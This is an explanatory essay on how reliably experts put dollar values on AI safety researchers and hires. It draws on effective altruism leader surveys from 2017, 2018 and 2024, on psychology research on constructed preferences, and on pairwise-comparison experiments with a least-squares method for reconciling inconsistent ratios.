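# How reliable are experts' tradeoff rates for allocating AI safety resources?

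## What is a tradeoff rate, and what would make one reliable?

A tradeoff rate is the amount of one good that a person judges equal in value to one unit of another. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, the two goods are usually money and work, and a typical rate is a number of dollars per researcher. Grantmakers, heads of research organisations and people choosing between a career and a donation rely on such rates, mostly without writing them down. Surveys have asked leaders in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the field's funding, for numerical rates. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1960s, first with gambles and later with environmental goods such as clean air, and have often found that the answer depends on how the question is asked.

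Suppose a funder has $1 million to give either to a general fund or to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. One such fund is the Transformative AI Fund, which the grantmaker EA Funds launched in 2026 with a seed grant of about $1 million. The donation would double that sum and, since the fund's grants are typically below $150,000, pay for seven or more extra projects. Ryan Kidd of MATS puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so $1 million would pay for 24. He also reports that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. If future fellows do as well, MATS adds one person to the field for every $51,000. The funder should choose MATS over the fund if one more such person is worth more than giving the fund another $51,000.

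Larger funders face the same comparison. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026.

### Why no market supplies the rate

Someone comparing a bicycle with a month's rent can look up both prices, and buyers who pay those prices show that they value the goods at least that much. AI safety research has no such buyers, because the people it would protect from harm neither order it nor pay for it.

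A salary is the nearest thing to a price for someone's work, but it measures what the work costs, not what it is worth. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, uses GiveWell to illustrate how much the two can differ. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year in donations, or $4 million per employee, while a typical salary was under $100,000. 80,000 Hours offers these figures to show that high valuations are possible, not to estimate what an employee is worth. Pay is also lower in the nonprofit sector than elsewhere. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites a 2013 comparison in which the median Stanford MBA earned $400,000 at age 38 and the average chief executive of a sizeable medical charity earned $232,000.

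*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares training programmes by how many quality-adjusted research years each million dollars buys. A funder can use that figure to rank two training programmes, but to compare either of them with a fund that also supports policy work, the funder still has to decide what a research year is worth.

### Asking for a rate

When a tradeoff has no price to look up, one has to ask people for the rate. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a person to state a judgment as a number. Here, this usually means asking an indifference question, in which the person gives the amount that would make two options equally good, such as "How large a donation to the fund would be exactly as good as one more trained researcher?" Choosing between two options is easier, but the statistician Jonas Moss points out that such choices cannot properly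 measure how much better one option is, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a funder who knows only that a researcher is better than $50,000 cannot tell whether a one-in-five chance of a researcher is better than $50,000.

An indifference question can be about a gain or a loss. Willingness to pay is the most someone would give up to gain something: a director might forgo up to $200,000 in donations to add a researcher to the team. Willingness to accept is the least someone would take as compensation for losing or forgoing something. The same director might refuse to part with that researcher for less than $600,000. Rotteveel et al. (2020), writing about healthcare, match willingness to pay to decisions where people stand to gain and willingness to accept to decisions where they stand to lose. The 2018 leader survey by 80,000 Hours asked what compensation would make up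 for losing a recent hire for three years, which is a willingness-to-accept question. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that had measured both willingness to pay and willingness to accept for the same good, and found that people on average demanded 3.28 times as much to give it up as they would pay to get it.

"Value" also needs to be specified as marginal or average. Marginal value is the value of one more unit, given the number already there, such as the value of raising a MATS cohort from 100 fellows to 101. Average value is the total value divided by the number of units, here the value of the whole cohort divided by 100. A new donation pays for the 101st fellow, who adds less value than the average fellow if the strongest applicants take the first places.

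Counterfactual value is the difference something makes compared with what would have happened without it. If half of the MATS alumni now in the field would have entered it anyway, each additional person costs the funder $102,000 instead of $51,000. Counterfactual value also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. In a made-up example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates for a job produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. The best candidate is worth $50,000 a year compared with an empty post, but $40,000 compared with the runner-up. In its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, Rethink Priorities therefore asked leaders separately about the value of a first-choice applicant over the second choice, of a filled role over an empty one, and of a person of the same potential joining the community at all.

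### Five tests

A rate can be unreliable in several ways, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about another. Five properties are worth testing separately:

- Coherence within one person. An expert's rates should multiply through. If a researcher is worth four fellowships and a fellowship is worth $100,000 of donations, the researcher should be worth $400,000 of donations. This requirement is multiplicative consistency.
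- Response to quantity. Ten researchers should get a higher value than one, though perhaps less than ten times as high, because the tenth may add less than the first. Scope insensitivity means that stated values change too little when the quantity changes. It is a standing charge against contingent valuation, the survey method that asks people to put a money value on a good that has no market price.
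- Resistance to irrelevant cues. A number that the expert happened to see beforehand should not pull the answer towards it (anchoring), and describing the same choice in other words should not change the answer (a framing effect).
- Stability over time and between people. The same expert should give roughly the same answer some months later unless something relevant has changed; how closely the two answers agree is the test–retest reliability. Well-informed experts who value the same thing should also land near one another.
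- Accuracy. The rate should match the real ratio between the values of the two goods.

The tests work best together, because an expert who answered "$1 million" to every question would resist all anchors and give the same answers a year later, failing only the test of whether answers change with the quantity. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values*, looked for both sensitivity to relevant changes and insensitivity to irrelevant ones, and found a mixed pattern when members of the public valued an energy tax and a river cleanup. Two people can also give very different rates and both be right. Rethink Priorities notes that leaders' answers may differ because their organisations are in different circumstances.

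Accuracy is the hardest property to test. For some goods, researchers can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Kanya et al. (2019) review such comparisons, using the term criterion validity. AI safety organizations don't trade researchers for donations, so this check is rarely available, and it would catch only one of two mistakes that 80,000 Hours distinguishes. In the first, a leader says that only $1 million could make up for losing a hire, but would accept $300,000. Real transactions would reveal this. In the second, a leader really would turn down $900,000, but would be wrong to, because the hire adds less than the leader believes. To detect this mistake, someone would have to know how much the hire reduced the risk from AI and how much the money would have reduced it elsewhere. Such effects may take many years to appear, and if no catastrophe comes, it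 will be hard to say whose work prevented it.

The spread of outcomes makes things worse. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. Suppose research careers follow the same pattern, and one fellow in a hundred produces nearly all the value. A group of 24 fellows would have no such fellow 79% of the time, so a funder who judged by results would usually conclude that the training had been worth almost nothing.

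Rates can pass the other four tests and still be inaccurate, because those tests cannot detect an error that all the answers share. For example, experts might value a trained researcher at $1 million and give rates that multiply through, respond to quantity, are unaffected by anchors, and match one another's year after year. But if they all assume that none of a training programme's trainees would have entered the field without it, when nine in ten would have, their rates for those trainees are ten times too high.

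Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one. If an expert values the same researcher at $100,000 on Monday and $1 million on Friday, with no news in between, at least one answer is wrong by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) or more, whatever the true value is.

### Why ratios go on a logarithmic scale

That calculation treats an error as a factor rather than a sum of money, and the same convention suits comparisons between experts. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so answers of 1 and 10 are as far apart as answers of 10 and 100. Each pair differs by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Subtraction would make the second gap ten times larger than the first (90 against 9). Tunçel and Hammitt measure the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay as a ratio, and their figure of 3.28 is about half an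 order of magnitude. The answers that Rethink Priorities collected typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude.

The convention also has a practical reason. A rate can be stated in either direction, and the ordinary mean depends on which one the analyst picks. Suppose one expert values a researcher at $100,000 and another at $10 million. The ordinary mean is $5.05 million per researcher. In researchers per $1 million, the same two values are 10 and 0.1. Their mean is 5.05, or about $198,000 per researcher. Averaging the logarithms gives $1 million per researcher in both directions.

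The logarithmic scale has no place for an expert who thinks that one more researcher would add nothing or do harm, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The weakest candidate in the 80,000 Hours example, who produces $100,000 and costs $100,000 to manage, adds nothing on net. Rethink Priorities reports ordinary means because they better capture the total value of many hires, even though a few very high answers can pull them far above the typical answer.

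### Held values and constructed values

What the tests can reveal depends on what a stated rate is. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put the doubt into the title of a 1991 paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*

One answer is that the expert already holds a value and reports it with more or less error. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), call it an "article of faith" among students of value that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, even if not in numerical form, and that careful questioning can bring them out. If that is right, inconsistent answers are measurement error, and more or better questions will get closer to the value the expert holds.

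On the rival view, people often construct the value while answering. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. People therefore have to work out specific preferences from more basic values, and they look for cues as they do. The wording of a question, or a number printed next to it, can then affect the answer.

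*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews preference reversals, which provide much of the evidence that people construct their preferences. In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the risky one. If they had already held a value for each bet, they should have ranked the bets the same way when choosing as when pricing.

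A second result bears more directly on indifference questions. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When respondents were asked to choose, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives in only 4% of cases. Filling in the missing figure is answering an indifference question, so asking experts for rates could give a funder the opposite ranking from asking them to choose.

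Two sceptical economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to eliminate reversals by using real incentives and controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals remained. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can evidently arrive at consistent values when they are repeatedly corrected.

There is also some evidence that people already hold values before they are asked about them. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value states of health, found little sign that reflection changed their preferences, though a minority may have developed theirs during the questioning. This does not contradict the casino result, because a person's values could well stay the same when they are given time to think, as in the health study, but change when the form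 of the answer changes, as in the casino experiment.

Experts seem to construct their dollars-per-researcher figures when a survey asks for them. Few have had any reason to settle on such a number before, and 80,000 Hours' impression was that most of the leaders it surveyed had answered after a couple of minutes' thought. Grantmakers compare projects far more often, but they get little of the feedback that made the preference reversals disappear. Unlike a choice between gambles, which is partly a matter of taste, a researcher's value to AI safety depends largely on facts, such as how much useful work the person will do and who would have done it otherwise. An expert who puts a figure together on the spot can still be right or wrong about those facts.

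If experts construct their tradeoff rates, it matters how they do it. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" of guidelines against common faults. A funder who agreed would want to see the steps behind a figure of $1 million per researcher, including the assumed share of trainees who would have entered the field anyway, because it may be possible to check that share even if nobody can check the final figure.

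## What rates have leaders given for hires and donations?

The best-known dollar values for staff in and around AI safety come from three surveys of leaders in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours ran the first two, in 2017 and 2018, and Rethink Priorities ran the third in 2024. The average value of a senior hire ranged from about $455,000 to about $8 million, depending on the year and the question.

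### Losing a hire for three years

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports the answers of 38 people, most of them senior staff, from organisations such as GiveWell, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. 80,000 Hours asked them to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and to name the compensation that would have made them indifferent to that person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years.

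The following year's survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents. It asked "how much financial compensation would you need to receive today" to accept "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" over a three-year period. Leaders now had to imagine losing a colleague the organisation had already trained, whereas in 2017 they had imagined a colleague arriving three years late. Under both wordings nobody else could employ the person either, so a leader who cared about the world as a whole had to count any work the person might have done elsewhere.

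| Hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1.0 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3.0 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.21 million |

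The means are well above the medians because a few leaders gave very large answers. For junior hires in 2017, the mean is above the 90th percentile. For senior hires that year, 80,000 Hours originally reported a mean of $7.6 million, then $3.6 million after leaving out one respondent. Since there were 24 answers, that respondent's must have been about $100 million. 80,000 Hours looked into the answer and concluded that it was not an error.

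In 2018, the 90th percentile of leaders' answers was about 53 times the 10th, for both senior and junior hires. Nine of the 27 leaders wanted $10 million or more in donations in exchange for a senior hire. The median for senior hires had tripled since 2017, although 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar.

Most of these hires were probably not AI safety researchers. Typical senior roles in 2018 were director of operations, director of research and chief executive, and typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer. AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI each supplied one respondent. The median of $450,000 is therefore a value for a junior hire in effective altruism generally, who might be an events organiser.

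80,000 Hours added that leaders' answers were about giving up extra donations, and that they would have answered differently about money already in their budgets. It also thought the figures were inflated because it had not asked leaders to consider what else the employee's time or the donor's money could achieve. An organisation that replaces a departed employee may take the replacement from another group, and leaders probably left out that harm, which probably lowered their figures.

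### What Open Philanthropy should pay for a researcher

In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add someone to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million and the mean was $3.29 million, with a 10th percentile of $350,000 and a 90th percentile of $8.2 million. The median was $1.43 million for someone able to join an AI strategy team and $950,000 for a policy researcher working on catastrophic biological risks.

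One row of the results has no label, but its position indicates that it is for a senior security staffer in the US government with an AI-related job. The staffer's median is $2.5 million, the same as the technical researcher's, but the mean is $11.83 million. A funder who used means instead of medians would therefore value the staffer more than three times as highly as the researcher, rather than equally.

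80,000 Hours expected these values to be higher than those for losing a hire for three years, because the community would gain a person for a whole career. But the researcher's median was slightly below the $3.0 million for three years of a senior hire. Impatience could explain part of this. In another question, leaders said how many years later two people of the same ability could arrive and still be as good as their last good hire arriving when they did. The median answer was two years. This implies that a hire today is worth twice as much as the same hire two years later, and 1.41 times as much as the same hire one year later, which is a discount rate of 41% a year. If the work itself is discounted at that rate, a 50-year career is worth only about one and a half times its first three years.

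The bigger difficulty is that the rate depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. 80,000 Hours thought some respondents had pictured a cut in that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future. Others may have pictured Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", which might go to global health in thirty years.

Two leaders can agree about how much good a researcher does and still give rates that differ fivefold. Suppose both think the researcher does as much good as $500,000 of this year's AI safety grants. One assumes that the money would come out of those grants and answers $500,000. The other assumes that it would come out of the least valuable grants Open Philanthropy will ever make, thinks those do a fifth as much good per dollar, and answers $2.5 million.

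In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 50 people with experience in AI alignment valued one more researcher from a programme like MATS at a median of $125,000, a twentieth of the 2018 figure.

### Misread questions

In 2017, many leaders answered one of 80,000 Hours' trickier questions with 1/x where they meant x. 80,000 Hours does not identify the question, but this mistake is easy to make when comparing funds. In 2018, for example, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what donation to a global health fund would be as valuable as $1,000 to a fund that builds the effective altruism community. A leader who thinks the global health fund achieves a tenth as much per dollar should answer $10,000. A leader who divides instead of multiplying will answer $100, which is too low by a factor of 100 and implies that the global health fund achieves more per dollar.

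A reversed price for a hire would be easy to spot because it would be a tiny fraction of a cent, but a reversed comparison between two funds, or between two kinds of researcher, looks like an ordinary opinion. A few reversed answers would barely move the median, but many could distort it.

The 2018 question about two later hires had another problem. 80,000 Hours meant respondents to count the second person's work anywhere in the community, but a few said they had given that person little value because their own organisation had no use for two people with the same skills. Three leaders said that two people arriving six months later would be only as good as one now, which implies a discount rate of 300% a year. Some of them may have been desperate for staff, but others may have misunderstood the question.

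### High values and slow hiring

Critics of the survey pointed out that these organisations were hiring slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified, though an organisation that would demand $450,000 to lose a junior employee might be expected to hire as many as it can. It seemed that either the figures were wrong or the organisations were behaving irrationally.

80,000 Hours answered that the question was about people the organisation had already hired. New recruits are worth less because the organisation still has to select and train them, and some will not work out.

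Leaders had also explained in 2017 why they did not offer higher pay. One thought that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%, and expected that existing staff would need the same rise. For an organisation with ten employees on $80,000 each, this would cost $400,000 a year. If it normally hired two people a year, it would gain one extra hire every five years, at a cost of $2 million. The rise might also help it keep existing staff for longer, but an organisation that valued a junior hire at $450,000 could still reasonably decide against it. Another leader could not think of a way to attract more qualified people with money, because "they just don't really exist".

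In its 2019 recap of the dispute, 80,000 Hours gave four possible explanations for the high figures.

80,000 Hours considered it quite likely that leaders were simply wrong. They may have set their figures too high because losing a colleague is easier to picture than how the team would adapt or what it could do with the money. They may also have forgotten that a departure would free up their own time, or been too proud of the people they had chosen. Other errors could have made the figures too low. A high figure implies that donations achieve little, so leaders of charities that need donations may have been reluctant to give one. Leaders in a hurry may also have overlooked that a junior employee can become a manager who makes further hiring possible.

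Alternatively, the best applicant may be much better than the next. 80,000 Hours mentions claims that researchers' output varies a hundredfold. An organisation that hires one or two people a year chooses from the top of the range, where the gaps between candidates are largest. If the heights of a hundred people follow a normal distribution, the gap between the tallest and the second tallest is about as large as the gap between the 36th and the 50th. Managing people also takes time, which widens the difference further. In 80,000 Hours' example of three candidates, the best produces 36% more than the runner-up, but adds five times as much value once the manager's time is subtracted. Such an organisation would try hard to keep the person it has and still reject the next applicant.

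The figures may also reflect how little an extra dollar is worth to these organisations. A rate in dollars per hire is the value of the hire divided by the value of one more dollar, so if a dollar becomes half as useful, the rate doubles. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants to expand has little use for an extra donation. Suppose a dollar does only a tenth as much good there as at the best alternative charity. A hire who does as much good as $300,000 given to that charity would then be worth $3 million in donations to the organisation. But the leader could pass the $3 million on to that charity, so a leader who remembered this would ask for only $300,000. 80,000 Hours doubted that all the leaders had remembered it.

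Finally, keeping an employee saves the cost of finding another. In an example with made-up numbers, 80,000 Hours supposes that a hiring round takes a month of senior staff time, which the organisation values at $100,000. Someone who has already been through the round is then worth $100,000 more than an equally good candidate who hasn't. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, it usually could not tell who would be a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial. Finding and training someone can take more than a year, and the organisation has to start again if the person turns out to be unsuitable.

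A funder would draw a different lesson from each of these explanations. If the best applicants are much better than the rest, the funder should pay for a wider search. If the organisations have more money than they can use, the funder should give to someone else. If recruitment is the main cost, helping organisations to assess candidates or keep their staff could do more good than paying for new positions. And if leaders were wrong, the funder should not rely on their figures.

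80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, so it advised job seekers, employers and funders not to rely on the precise figures. It thought the figures were most relevant to the recent hires, who might be considering leaving for a well-paid job and donating to their old employer. Even they could not use the figures to compare their work with donations to a different organisation.

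### Evidence for a shortage of people

80,000 Hours still gave the answers some weight. Many leaders gave high values in both years, so a few extreme respondents cannot fully explain the high figures. Even without the answer of about $100 million, the average for a senior hire in 2017 was $3.6 million.

Leaders' answers to other questions in the same surveys also indicated that organisations were shorter of people than of money. In 2018, leaders rated how much each shortage held them back, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. In the 2017 survey, 18 leaders estimated how much more good their organisations would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. Their average estimates were 36% more with the funding and 48% more with the applicants.

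These answers support the direction of the hire figures but provide little evidence of their size. A leader who considers talent the tighter constraint could value a junior hire at $150,000 or at $1.5 million. The questions were also vague in places. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people may have understood a doubling of the applicant pool in quite different ways.

80,000 Hours also warns that leaders may have had the 2017 figures in mind when they answered in 2018, since people had widely discussed and largely accepted those figures. Rethink Priorities, which has seen several versions of the question over the years, noted in a reply to readers of its 2024 survey that all of them had produced very high values. If the values are misleading, it suspects social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, more than confusion about the question. Rewording the question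 would not remove this bias if leaders always feel they should speak highly of their staff.

### The genie question

For a future survey, 80,000 Hours drafted a question that was meant to avoid several of these problems. A leader is about to make a junior or senior hire, and a genie offers a choice between a person and a sum of money:

- The genie creates a new applicant out of thin air. In percentage terms, this applicant is as much more productive than the next best one as the leader's last hire seemed to be when the leader was deciding whether to hire them. The leader should also count any good the person does later at other organisations.
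- The genie distributes $X among any organisations or people the leader chooses, to improve the world as much as possible.

The leader then states the value of X that would make the two offers equally good.

The question compares the new applicant with the next best one because somebody else could do the job. It asks about the last hire as they looked during the hiring round so that the leader doesn't use what they learned about the person afterwards. The leader can send the money anywhere, so a well-funded organisation no longer has a reason to give a huge figure. Both offers are gains, so the answer does not depend on how much more people demand for a loss than they would pay for a gain.

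80,000 Hours called this question a very rough, untested draft and listed problems with it. People find it easier to answer concrete questions about someone they know than hypothetical ones about a future applicant. A longer, more complicated question is also less intuitive, which could make the answers less reliable even as their meaning becomes clearer. One critic urged 80,000 Hours to drop such hypotheticals and instead ask organisations how their pay compares with other employers' and how hard they find it to fill roles. Those answers would be easier to check, but they would not give a funder a dollar value for a researcher.

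### Three questions in 2024

Rethink Priorities left out the genie and separated several things that the older question had combined. It surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders whose organisations build and coordinate the effective altruism community. The organisers had invited people with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding, so the respondents were not specifically AI safety leaders.

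Rethink Priorities asked leaders for three amounts of compensation, each for a junior and a senior position. The first was how much their organisation would need to receive, in a typical hiring round, to be indifferent between hiring its favourite applicant and hiring its second choice. The second was how much it would need if nobody filled the role. The third was how much money the community would need to receive, for example through a major funder, to make up for the absence of a person who would otherwise have joined it and had the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

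| Compensation for | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the role empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The person not joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, but they still bear on the puzzle of slow hiring. On average, respondents valued giving a senior role to the second choice at $994,722 more than leaving it empty. That is about 69% of the first choice's value, and the share was similar for junior roles. This does not fit well with the idea that the best applicants are far better than everyone else. However, the median value of a second-choice junior applicant was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of making a hire. An organisation could then value its first choice highly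 and still sensibly reject the runner-up, even if the two were not very different.

The leaders had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered spending priorities, AI safety and the growth of the movement. Two later wrote that they had felt rushed. One was especially cautious about the monetary values, because such estimates had seldom been discussed and were hard to produce in a few minutes. Rethink Priorities had heard that the questions about hires were particularly difficult to understand, and warned that the answers might partly reflect confusion.

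### How the wording may have lowered the figures

In 2018 the mean for a senior hire was $7.4 million. In 2024 it was $1.45 million when the alternative was an empty role, and about $455,000 when it was the second choice. The means for a junior hire fell from $1.05 million to about $272,000 and $89,000. Rethink Priorities points out that the older question was about losing an existing employee, for three years, with nobody else able to employ that person, and without any allowance for a replacement. For a senior hire, these differences could add up as follows:

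1. The 2018 question fixed the loss at three years, while the 2024 question gave no period for the empty role. If leaders assumed that they would fill it within a year, they were pricing one year instead of three. A third of $7.4 million is about $2.5 million.
2. In 2018 the person could not work for anyone. In 2024 a rejected applicant could take another job. If the applicant would do 40% as much good there, the world loses only 60% of the value, which brings $2.5 million down to $1.5 million. That is already close to the $1.45 million that leaders gave for an empty role.
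3. In 2018 the organisation lost a colleague it had already tested and trained. In 2024 it lost an applicant who might still turn out to be a poor fit, which would lower the value further.
4. Hiring the second choice fills the job after all. This reduced the mean from $1.45 million to about $455,000.

The one-year period and the 40% are assumptions, chosen to show that ordinary readings of the question are enough to produce a fall of this size. Only the effect of the second choice comes from the data, because the same group of leaders priced both the empty role and the runner-up.

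No one has shown that the wording caused the rest of the fall. Testing this would require asking similar leaders the old and new questions at the same time. The 2018 and 2024 surveys reached different groups, and with so few answers, one or two very high ones can change the mean a lot. Money may also have become more valuable to the organisations. Those at the 2024 forum reported that they could use another $86.25 million over the next year before their extra spending became less than half as cost-effective. If an extra dollar did more good in 2024 than in 2018, a hire would have been worth fewer dollars even under the old question.

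The question about a person joining the community produced a senior mean of $7.3 million, almost the same as in 2018. Rethink Priorities considers the values from this question more in line with the earlier ones, and says it is reasonable for them to be higher than the other two because they cover a person's lifetime impact. But the similarity to 2018 is hard to interpret because the two figures cover different periods. The older figure is for three years of work, or about $2.5 million a year, while the newer one comes to about $240,000 a year over a 30-year career. Leaders who heavily discount later work could defend both figures, but others would have to explain a tenfold difference. Rethink Priorities nevertheless used the junior figure to suggest that a project that recruits one such person a year could justify a budget of $2 million.

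### Since 2024

There seems to be no newer survey of this kind. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of work published on hiring in the field by late April 2026, cites the 2024 forum survey but no later survey of what a hire is worth in money. It also warns that the only available sources on many points are outdated or unreliable.

The argument about slow hiring has continued without a tradeoff rate between hires and donations. Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 appeal for job applicants, that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such work, and named five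 organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

Coefficient Giving replied that it did hire people straight from university, but could take on only a limited number before it needed more experienced managers. It also lacked the staff to check every grantee's claim that it could use more money. 80,000 Hours had given much the same answer, that a good employee can be worth a great deal to an organisation that cannot take on many more.

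The $30 million is the amount a grantmaker moves, not the value of hiring one. If the money would otherwise go out a year later, the hire is worth only the loss avoided by preventing that delay. Leaders' median discount rate for future donations in 2018 was 16% a year, which makes $30 million a year from now worth about $25.9 million today. The hire would then be worth about $4.1 million in that first year, before subtracting salary and those scarce managers' time. Someone who expects the most important opportunities in AI safety to disappear within a few years would use a higher discount rate and so value the hire more.

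## Do one expert's rates agree with one another?

The leader surveys could hardly have revealed inconsistencies in a leader's rates, because they never asked anyone for the same rate in two ways. In 2018, for example, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to compare each of three funds with a fourth, the EA Community Fund. Three comparisons are just enough to place four funds on one scale, so no set of answers could be inconsistent. Testing for multiplicative consistency requires at least one more question, such as a direct comparison between the global health fund and the animal welfare fund.

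In 2022, Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute ran two small experiments that could reveal such contradictions, one about research documents and the other about AI safety grants. Since the 1990s, health economists have looked for the same kind of contradiction in judgments about patients.

### Fifteen documents

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports how six researchers in effective altruism valued 15 documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app that showed two documents at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere expected the six to influence several million dollars of grants between them.

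The app chose the pairs with a sorting algorithm that made circular rankings impossible, so nobody could put A above B, B above C and C above A. Only the sizes of the ratios could conflict, and they did. One researcher, Misha Yagudin, judged document K to be twice as valuable as J, L to be 100 times as valuable as K, and M to be twice as valuable as L. These answers imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when Yagudin compared the two directly, the answer was 33 times.

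Gavin Leech had paid particular attention to consistency, and Sempere found his answers generally consistent. But those answers implied that two documents differed in value by a factor of 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

The researchers' ratings also covered very different ranges. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable document 5.1 orders of magnitude above the least valuable, while Leech's ratings spanned 12.6. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry about a voting reform group, on the grounds that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Another commenter pointed to an argument that charities in the same field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

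Some of the conflict may come from the word "value". A few participants did not know whether it meant everything a document had led to or only what would not have happened without it. The difference could be very large for Shannon's paper, since someone else might have worked out information theory soon afterwards. A researcher who switched between the two meanings would give conflicting ratios even if each ratio was reasonable.

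### Repairing the answers

Sempere combined conflicting answers by taking the geometric mean of the ratios that different routes gave for the same two documents. If three routes make one document 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as another, the combined ratio is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. For Yagudin's two routes, it is 115. But this method gives a route with three judgments, each of which could be wrong, as much weight as a single direct judgment.

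A commenter suggested placing every document on a logarithmic scale and choosing the positions that fit all the answers best. Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, worked this out as a statistical model. Each stated ratio is the ratio of two underlying values, multiplied by a random error:

stated ratio of i to j = (vᵢ / vⱼ) × e^(σεᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value that the person places on document i, εᵢⱼ is a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the typical size of the person's errors. Taking natural logarithms, and writing bᵢ for the logarithm of vᵢ, turns this into a linear regression:

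log(stated ratio) = bᵢ − bⱼ + σεᵢⱼ

One document's value is fixed at 1, because ratios alone cannot determine the overall level. Least squares then finds the values of b that minimize the sum of squared errors.

In Yagudin's four answers, for example, the indirect route gives 400 and the direct answer is 33. These differ by a factor of 12.1, or 2.5 in natural logarithms. Least squares spreads that gap evenly over the four comparisons, because squaring penalizes one large correction more than several small ones with the same total. Each comparison moves by a factor of 1.87, the fourth root of 12.1.

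| Comparison | Stated ratio | Repaired ratio |
|---|---|---|
| K to J | 2 | 1.07 |
| L to K | 100 | 53.6 |
| M to L | 2 | 1.07 |
| M to J | 33 | 61.6 |

The repaired links multiply to about 62, the same as the repaired direct answer. This is closer to the original direct answer of 33 than to the links' original product of 400 because the direct answer contains one error and the links contain three.

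The repair also makes K and J almost equal, although Yagudin had judged K to be twice as valuable. The model assumes that people make errors of the same relative size whether they compare documents of similar value or documents whose values differ a hundredfold. If Yagudin was sure about both factors of two, only the other two answers should change, which makes M 115 times as valuable as J. When people say how uncertain they are, Moss suggests using a weighted version that changes the answers they doubt most by the largest amount.

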